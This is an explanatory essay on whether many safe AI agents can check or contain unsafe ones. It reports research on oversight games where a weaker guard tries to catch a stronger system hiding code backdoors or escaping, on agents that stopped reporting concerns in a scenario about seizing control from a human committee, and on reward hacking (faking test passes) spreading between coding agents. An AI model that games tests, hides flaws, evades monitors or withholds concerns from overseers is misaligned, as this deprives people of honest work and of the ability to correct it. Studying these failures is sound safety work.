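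These attackers are laggards, using models some way behind the frontier, and they succeed because many of their targets haven't taken basic precautions. The NCSC found that the agents exploited nothing new and gave typical attackers no new abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked passwords and badly configured systems among the usual ways in. Defences against these have existed for years, but some organisations still haven't adopted them. In the timing model, these organisations have a defence time of many years, so no realistic lag could protect them.

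The safe majority could afford to stop most of these attacks but hasn't spent enough to do so. This fits Christiano's warning about people who care about other things. It also fits the many-to-one problem, because attackers can target the organisations that neglected their security.

It is hard to say how large the rise has been. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's annual report, which counts 1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant. But that report covers the year to August 2026, before the rise began. The security company Infrawatch found the attack software on 8,105 computers, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

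Frontier models can do much more than exploit leaked passwords. In a test AISI published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

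If the attack takes less than a day, the lag is almost all the time that defenders have. The measured lag in computer security was six to seven months in October 2026. If it stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with this ability by about the summer of 2027, and a defence that takes nine months to prepare would not be ready by then, even if work on it began when the test came out.

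The test made some things easier for the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, so the test gives little evidence of how the models would fare against an active defender, who needs to catch only one of many steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Haigh also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days.

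### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI is also making formal verification, a stronger kind of defence, practical. Programmers usually look for security flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, but they can never try every input. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. It has historically taken experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

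In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source code libraries that many other programs use. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, so the code had already been tested extensively.

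*Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина, describes how Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into exact mathematical statements, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning or read 180 million lines. When Claude found a flaw, it corrected the code and wrote a new proof. One flaw, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it.

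Proofs could change the balance between attack and defence because they rule out a whole class of flaws at once. If the company's 100 flaws in the example were all of one kind, a defender with a proof covering that kind would fix all 100 instead of 95, and even an attacker with a thousand times as many agents would find none of that kind.

So far, the proofs cover only simple programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They guarantee only the stated properties. Even a perfect proof of the software would not prevent phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing information such as passwords, or the misuse of valid accounts. ITPro reports that these were two of the four starting points that together accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations.

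The evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage in the short run, because an attack can take hours while organisations take months or years to improve their security. This advantage may not be permanent, since most known attacks had known remedies and AI is making better ones cheaper. The damage has also been recoverable so far. Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) mentions an AI-enabled attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that left some services offline a week later. Such disruption is serious, but an organisation can restore its computers from backups.

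### Why biology may differ

People can't be restored from backups, and no software update can make them immune to a new virus. Once defenders identify the virus, they have to design and test a vaccine, then manufacture and deliver billions of doses, while the virus spreads without further help from the attacker.

A head start in AI also helps less against a new virus than against a cyberattack, because defenders can look for software flaws before anyone attacks but can't make a vaccine for a virus they don't know about. If work on the vaccine begins only after the virus is released, a six-month lead in AI doesn't shorten it. The lead still helps with general preparations, and Barten and Martin suggest better monitoring for new diseases and making medical countermeasures at many sites.

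On the other hand, a biological attack is harder to carry out than a computer attack. An AI can try to break into a thousand networks in a day, but making a virus takes a laboratory, materials and someone to do the work. Each of these gives the majority a chance to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. If such obstacles raise the attack time from one month to 12, the laggard in the timing model needs 18 months instead of seven, so preparations that take 15 months are ready in time.

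There is much less evidence on biological weapons than on computer security. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the UK's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in December 2026 that her agency was tracking the risk of rogue actors using AI to develop biological weapons, but the Associated Press' account of the speech mentions no actual case. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attackers, but they base this rating on argument.

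The need to obey the law could also matter more in biology. Barten and Martin mention vaccines that spread from person to person, which might keep up with a fast-moving virus. But these vaccines would also reach people who hadn't agreed to be vaccinated, so a government might not be able to use them legally. The lack of consent wouldn't stop an attacker from releasing a virus.

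## Can many weaker systems match or check a stronger one?

A safe majority may consist mostly of weaker systems, because the strongest models cost far more to run. Many weak agents might still match one strong agent by working together, for example to find the flaws in a hospital's software before an attacker does. They might also judge a strong agent's work, such as by looking for traps hidden in its code. Experiments so far are more encouraging about doing work than about judging it.

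### Rebuilding software with 1,024 agents

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) gave teams of up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild a program from scratch. The agents could run a finished copy of the program to see how it behaved, but they couldn't read its code or use the internet. The study used the five hardest of the 200 tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark. Two of the five were to rebuild FFmpeg, which processes video, and pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

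Every agent was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none was in charge. Each one read a shared log of findings, announced which part of the program it would build, tested its code against the original, merged it into the common version and then chose another part.

The researchers scored each rebuilt program by the share of hidden tests it passed. The average score over the five tasks was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. They tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, where the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents reached 30% within half an hour, while 8 agents took an hour and a half and a single agent hadn't reached it after two hours.

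The teams had far more computation as well as more members, since 128 agents running for most of six hours do over 100 times as much processing as one. Zhan and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A test with a different model found a similar pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, cited in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), covers teams of one to 100 agents on tasks lasting 24 hours. Scores rose with team size, but each additional agent helped less than the one before.

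### What a doubling is worth

In the software experiment, the seven doublings from one agent to 128 added an average of 1.35 percentage points each. Returns are logarithmic when every doubling adds about the same amount, so the second agent adds about as much as the next two together, or the next four after that. On pandoc, the gain per doubling shrank, from 2.4 points for each of the first seven to 1.4 for each of the last three.

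Because returns to adding agents are logarithmic, a larger team is a poor substitute for a much more capable agent. Suppose each doubling of a team's size always added 1.35 points to its score. The team would need about 170 agents to match a single agent that scored 10 points higher than one of its members. It would need about 28,000 to make up 20 points and 4.7 million to make up 30.

The same reasoning suggests when it is better to run many weaker agents than a few stronger ones. The chips shipped through 2027 could run 11 to 58 times as many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents as frontier agents. At 1.35 points per doubling in the number of agents, that advantage adds 5 to 8 points. If a single frontier agent outscores a single DeepSeek agent by more than 8 points on a task, the frontier team wins whenever both teams have the same number of chips. This assumes that both models gain equally from each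 doubling, which nobody has tested.

The gap between successive models can be small enough for a team of the weaker model to close. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a table in R&D World (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team, while Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, scored 88.0% alone. Anthropic reports that a team of the older Opus 4.6 scored 86.6%, more than Opus 4.8 alone. But Mythos 5 scored 93.3% as a team, so the weaker teams beat the stronger models only when the stronger models worked alone.

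### Ten attempts and a way to choose

Agents can benefit from numbers without cooperating if they all attempt the same task separately and submit only the best result. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) expresses this benefit in Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Ten times as many independent attempts add exactly 400 points.

If you make ten attempts and an equally good opponent makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. One of yours will therefore be best ten times out of eleven, which is how often a player with a 400-point Elo lead would win. A hundred attempts are equivalent to an 800-point lead, and a thousand to a 1,200-point lead. A model that leads by 800 points would be about level with the best of a hundred attempts by the weaker one.

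This exchange rate only applies if someone can tell which attempt is best. Hackers often can, because they know at once whether a break-in has worked. At the prices AISI reported for its long simulated attack, one attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each DeepSeek attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one succeeded, but if the model lacked a skill that the attack requires, all 71 would fail.

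Choosing the best of a hundred long reports or scientific plans is much harder, because the judge has to recognise quality that most of the attempts lack. More attempts at this kind of work help only to the extent that the judge can identify the better ones.

### When extra agents get in the way

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget, to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. Teams ranged from 81% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that their members could divide between them, to 70% worse, on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before.

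Coordination helped less as the single agent got better. Once one agent could complete about 45% of a task set, adding others tended to lower the score. A team with a fixed budget has to use part of it on messages, and the messages leave out some of each agent's information. A strong agent working alone avoids both problems and makes fewer mistakes that other agents could correct.

The 45% figure is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains 37% of the variation in results. It doesn't conflict with the software experiment, where a single agent averaged 19% and larger teams got more computation. On BrowseComp, teams improved on single agents that already scored above 80%, though the improvement may also reflect a larger budget.

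Zarov and colleagues found that much of a team's advantage comes from extra computation. They trained a model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work as a chief agent with up to eight specialists, all using the same weights. On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, the full team scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for one agent. But across many tests, a single agent recovered about four-fifths of the team's gain when it was allowed to write as many tokens as the whole team. The team's main advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time, which could still decide a race between an attacker and a defender.

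The model had also been trained to work in a team. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models without this training into the same kind of organisation, each scored lower than it did alone on 12 of 16 tests.

Spending more to run a team of agents doesn't reliably improve results either. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building software, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, but only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. The money could instead be spent on letting one agent reason for longer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists the usual explanations for such disappointing returns: duplicated work, too little variety among agents and rising coordination overhead.

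Teams need checking as well as coordination. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members worked separately multiplied individual errors about 17-fold, while teams with a central agent that checked the results multiplied them about fourfold. This checking is harder when the agent being checked is more capable than the checker.

### A guard 400 points weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of catching a stronger system falls as the gap in capability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent some harm, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Many pairs of models played each game, and each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The chance that the Guard wins is:

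1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini leads by 400 points, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which can differ from general capability. Engels and colleagues represented general capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises linearly with general capability, then levels off when the model plays perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is more intelligent than the other.

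The slope of the line can differ between the two roles. As both sides advance, oversight gets easier if greater capability improves Guards faster than Houdinis, and harder if it improves Houdinis faster.

A Guard that can't oversee a much stronger system directly might oversee it through a chain of intermediate systems. The Guard first checks a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the Guard for the next one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

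For example, suppose a Houdini is 1,000 points more capable than the Guard, but the game gives Guards an 800-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis. If capability improves both roles at the same rate, one step succeeds 24% of the time, while a chain of five steps succeeds 86% of the time. Without the 800-point advantage, one step succeeds only 0.3% of the time, and a chain of five does even worse. A chain therefore can't make oversight work if a Guard has no better than even odds against an equally capable Houdini.

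For each of four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the Guard's chance of beating a Houdini with a 400-point lead in general capability, using the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | Guard's task | Which role gains more from capability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among six players | Guard | 13.5% |
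| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is by far the highest of the four games, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other three games, the weaker system failed at least 86% of the time. Its estimated success rate in all four games falls further as the stronger system improves.

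Mafia comes closest to having many weak systems check one strong system, because five villagers discuss whom to suspect and then vote. Engels and colleagues didn't vary the number of villagers, so their results don't show how much adding more would help.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told models to deceive, and escaping from a company in a story takes different skills from actually escaping. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the flaws better. The exact percentages are therefore poor predictions for real systems, but the results show that oversight can depend as much on the task as on the gap in capability.

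### Judges that share blind spots

Adding more weak overseers may help if they notice different things. If each of ten overseers independently has a 10% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, at least one will spot it 65% of the time. False alarms also add up, so if each overseer wrongly flags 5% of sound programs, the ten together will flag 40% of them. If all ten have the same blind spots, the chance of catching the flaw stays at 10%.

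Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between models affects their judgement of one another. They built a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on accuracy, because two accurate models will often agree just by both being right. If each answers 90% of four-option questions correctly, they will agree on about 81% by chance. If they agree on 90%, their CAPA score is 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident answer.

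Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models' written answers to difficult questions were correct, without seeing the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. This was partly because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right only 41% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama was right 51% of the time.

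Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem, since similarity mattered across model families too. Among 130 models that Goel and colleagues compared, the more capable ones also tended to make more similar mistakes, so oversight could become less varied just as people rely on it more.

Differences between models can also help a weaker one teach a stronger one. In another experiment, small models were trained on a task and then labelled training examples for larger models that hadn't been trained on it. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than their teachers' 79.2%. They tended to gain more when student and teacher made different mistakes. The teachers were smaller but started out better at the task, so this is only partial evidence that a weak system can supervise one that outperforms it.

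All these results are correlations. To show that similarity itself causes the bias, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. The judging results also come from questions with known answers, where mistakes are easier to recognise than in a long plan.

A judge that notices a problem also has to report it. During the training of Avalon-M1-Mini, the share of team runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. But in an invented scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, the agents became less likely to raise concerns with people. Early in training, every team reported a concern to an independent inspector. Later, at most 7% reported one or petitioned the committee, although no agent took control. Reporting also collapsed in a scenario about a cyberattack, while in one about a doctored safety report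 it fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training rewarded the team's results and never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they haven't tested this.

### Seven agents competing for a limited resource

Shared habits can also cause problems when agents compete. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource, like drivers deciding whether to go to a small charging station. The resource had room for one to six agents, depending on the experiment. An agent scored a point if it used the resource when there was room, or held back when too many others tried to use it. Otherwise it lost a point.

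Each agent saw how many had tried in recent rounds, and a small language model forecast the next number. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Agents choose at random, with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents.
2. Agents with identical models learn from their scores.
3. Agents have different models but don't learn.
4. Agents have different models and learn.
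5. Agents also form groups with others that behave similarly.

When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the random choosers caused the least overload and the identical learners the most. When it had room for more than half, levels four and five did best, with almost no overload. Groups helped when the resource was scarce because they divided the agents into blocs that didn't all move together. With room for only one agent, level five overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, but agents that followed their model's forecast won 84.2% of the time, mostly by holding back.

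The experiment doesn't support a claim as broad as the paper's title. "Intelligence" here means variety, learning and group formation, all in models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The agents formed groups by a rule Johnson programmed, not one they invented. The comparison also favours the simplest agents, which received exactly the right probability for the available capacity, while the others never learned the capacity or how many agents were competing.

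Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with larger commercial models and told the models the capacity. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents tossing coins would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning look at the same history and make the same decision at the same time.

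The gap between large and small models may have another cause, because the researchers also varied the agents' personalities and how much randomness affected their choices. In groups of three large models with room for one, overload was 25% when all the agents were cautious and 89% when all were optimists.

In both studies, small groups of agents repeatedly made one simple choice and had no way to agree on a schedule for taking turns. The 1,024 agents rebuilding pandoc faced a related problem whenever two of them wanted to work on the same part of the program, but they could settle it by messaging each other.

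## How many misbehaving agents does it take to turn the rest?

A safe majority can only contain an unsafe minority if the majority stays safe. AI agents that work together read one another's messages and build on one another's code, so misbehaviour can spread between them. If one bad agent in ten can make the other nine misbehave, a population that is 90% safe may soon be entirely unsafe.

Researchers study this risk with committed minorities, which are agents that hold one position whatever the others do. The tipping point is the share of committed agents at which the rest of the group switches to their position. In groups of AI agents, it has ranged from zero to more than 60%, depending on the model, the question and which agents talk to each other.

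### Overturning an agreed letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 or 48 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked the letter Q or M without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few games and didn't know it belonged to a larger group.

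Groups that started with no history soon settled on one letter. The researchers then started new groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, and included committed agents that always played the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that made the whole group switch.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
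|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 group gave up Q without any committed agents, while the Llama 2 group gave up M only when committed agents made up two-thirds of it. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment that found a tipping point of 25% in groups of people, and theoretical models that predict one between 10% and 40%. The AI figures are rough because each comes from ten runs or fewer and one agent is about 4% of a group of 24.

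M was harder to overturn than Q for three of the four models. A single agent with no memory had almost no preference between the letters, so testing one agent in isolation would have missed this. The preference for M came from how agents reacted to their early games. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't, but it treated the two letters slightly differently when its memory was mixed. By its third game it chose M 56% of the time, and all 40 groups of this model eventually settled on M.

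In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) later found even larger differences between directions. They calculated the tipping points between eight words for emotions in large populations. With one DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but changing back took more than 63%. They also found that moving a group in stages sometimes takes fewer committed agents than switching it directly. A group that resists one alternative may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

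### Following the majority against a preference

Agents choosing between Q and M had no reason to prefer either one except to match the others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether agents would also follow a majority whose opinion they would otherwise reject. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels.

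In most of the experiments, 50 copies of one model each supported one of two opinions. One agent at a time saw a list of what all the others supported and chose again. It received no arguments and had no memory, even of its own last choice. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent picked the first opinion followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to +1 if everyone supports the first. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number β (beta) measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is zero, they choose at random. The number h measures the model's own leaning and is positive if the model favours the first opinion.

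Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. If the group is evenly split, each agent has a 69% chance of picking the first opinion, so the group soon favours it. But if only five of the 50 agents support it at the start, m is −0.8 and the chance is 8%. That is less than the 10% who support it, so support shrinks and settles at about 6%. The group then stays with an opinion it would have rejected if it had started evenly split.

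With a stronger leaning, support for the first opinion grows. If h is 0.4, the same five supporters give each agent a 17% chance of picking it. If all the agents chose again at once in each round, average support would rise from 10% to 17%, 26%, 42% and then 72%.

A group can only get stuck if β is above 1 and the leaning, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

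where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3, so agents that conform more can get stuck with opinions they like less. In simulations that began with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, this limit correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Larger models tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was large in only one of three families. More capable agents are therefore not necessarily harder to turn.

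De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" to mean only that a stuck group holds the opposite of the opinion it would normally reach. The agents chose between pairs of options, including pizza or pasta and opposing sides of contested political questions. They had only their own leanings and what the others supported to go on. The experiment is good evidence that agents conform, but weaker evidence that they would follow a majority into causing serious harm.

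### When 35 agents are 41% of the group

De Marzo and colleagues warn in their summary that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a population irreversibly. In their main example, 50 Gemma agents chose whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex. Gemma agents normally favoured self-identification, but the group switched to biological sex after the researchers added 35 agents committed to that position. It didn't switch back after the 35 left.

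The paper expresses the size of the attack as the ratio of committed to ordinary agents, which is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. The committed agents are therefore 35 ÷ 85, or 41%, of the whole group. A ratio z converts to a share of z ÷ (1 + z). In a contrasting example, the researchers added 225 committed agents to a group of 50 that favoured renewable energy. The committed agents made up 82% of the combined group, but the original 50 went back to favouring renewable energy after the committed agents left.

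De Marzo and colleagues report that smaller numbers can be enough for other questions, in some cases fewer than 10%. Their formula shows why, and the table applies it to 50 ordinary agents with β set to 2 and three invented leanings.

| Leaning of the ordinary agents | Committed agents needed | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 against the committed agents' opinion | about 20 | 28% |
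| None | about 9 | 16% |
| 0.2 towards the committed agents' opinion | about 2 | 4% |

In this example, pushing a group into an opinion it leans against takes seven times the share of committed agents needed to bring it back. The naming game showed a similar asymmetry between M and Q. If agents lean towards safe behaviour, an attacker needs a large minority to turn the group, while a few committed safe agents may be enough to return it to safe behaviour.

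Once the group has switched, the new opinion persists even if the committed agents leave. Each remaining agent sees a large majority for it and follows that majority, although none has the attack in its memory.

### Twelve agents and a security alert

Other groups of agents have recovered. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) gave agents a task closer to real work. Twelve copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly chose whether to keep the same security alert open for human review or dismiss it. As in the naming game, the agents met in pairs, earned points for making the same choice and remembered their last five encounters.

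After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced one to six agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert. In the main tests, the replacements posed as senior experts and gave a fixed argument for dismissal. The alert was deliberately borderline, and honest groups dismissed it about 53% of the time.

Magistrali and Shani forecast the effect of an attack using only the behaviour of honest agents:

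1. Record how often an honest agent dismisses the alert when its memory contains zero, one, two, three, four or five dismissals by partners.
2. Calculate how often dismissals would appear in agents' memories during an attack. If four of the 12 agents always dismiss and the other eight do so 65% of the time, 77% of remembered choices will be dismissals.
3. Find the rate that sustains itself, meaning that agents who see that many dismissals go on to dismiss at the rate assumed in step 2.

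| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissals by the others | Measured dismissals by the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (17%) | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 (33%) | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 (42%) | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The forecasts were off by less than one percentage point. A constant guess of 65% would also have met the researchers' target of five points, but its average error would have been five times as large. The same method predicted the results for groups of 24 and 48 to within about three points, although its forecasts were consistently a little too high.

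Replacing five of the 12 agents with committed ones raised dismissals among the rest by about 15 points, and each extra committed agent added a little more, with no tipping point in these results. When the researchers replaced six committed agents with honest ones after 5 or 30 rounds, average dismissals returned to about 53%.

Averages can hide brief relapses. Magistrali and Shani count a group as "captured" when dismissal has been the latest choice of at least three-quarters of its honest agents for three rounds in a row. In another test, they removed the six committed agents without replacing them. All four groups left the captured state within nine rounds but entered it again about 50 rounds later. These relapses may reflect chance rather than lasting damage. Agents that dismiss an alert half the time will sometimes do so together, and this is more likely in a group of six than in a group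 of 12. One of eight groups that never contained an attacker also met the definition.

### Why one group recovered and the other didn't

The two studies reach different conclusions about lasting effects, but their mathematics is compatible. Suppose an attack raises support for an opinion by ten percentage points. If the agents respond by raising support by more than ten points, the change can reinforce itself and last after the attackers leave, but if they raise it by less, the change fades.

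In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, β is the largest possible response to a small change, so a group can only get stuck if β is above 1. The corresponding limit for the security agents was 0.90. A ten-point push would therefore shrink to at most nine points after one step and 8.1 after two, and would eventually disappear.

Several differences could explain the weaker response. The security agents saw five past encounters instead of everyone's current opinion, and they had evidence about the alert to weigh against the majority. They also ran on a small Llama model that tends to conform less. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, groups of this model returned to their usual opinion on gender classification whatever opinion they started with, while groups of Gemma stayed with the one they started with.

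How randomly the agents choose may also matter. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, which was 0.7 for the security agents and 0.2 for the others. When Magistrali and Shani recalculated their limit for lower temperatures, it rose to 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 1.19 at 0.2. Above a limit of 1, their proof no longer shows that the group must recover, though the group might still do so. But De Marzo and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference to two other models.

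Neither team ran its own task under the other's conditions, so nobody knows which difference matters most. The security result is also less certain than it looks, because the margin of error on the 0.90 extends to 1.02. Anyone who relies on a group of agents to recover after an attack would have to measure this response for their own model and task.

### One accepted cheat

Committed agents in these experiments influenced others by repeating a choice, but an agent can also influence others by showing them something that works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could cheat on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions to report any problem they couldn't solve and not to get around the test, for example by writing code that just returned the expected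 answer.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone and 94% of the time when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result. Vaid then tested three models with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one | Cheated with three |
|---|---|---|---|
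| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than 7%, probably because of one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resistance to bad examples may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

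Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the working code for them to copy. Deleting rejected code from the record might work better, but the experiments didn't test this.

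Weak agents can also pass cheating on to stronger ones. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a 2026 paper, reports that cheating spread through shared code and memory from agents built on small open-weight models to agents built on more capable closed models.

### A cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also tested how far cheating spreads in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' previous code. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, the share in that later round was only 12%.

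One cheater in 256 did not by itself turn 30% of the network. About 21 of the other 191 agents (11%) cheated early on, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these early cheats must have had another cause. A further experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail was a cause. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of them cheated, although none had seen a cheat. Cheating then also spread locally, since 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

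In networks given a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Each agent in the network experiment worked on only one problem, so none of them had cheated earlier and then stopped. So the same arrangement can produce widespread cheating on one task and none on another.

Whether cheating carries over to new work seems to depend on memory. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

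Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did. In another test, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat if nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

### Fourteen cheaters and 24 whistleblowers

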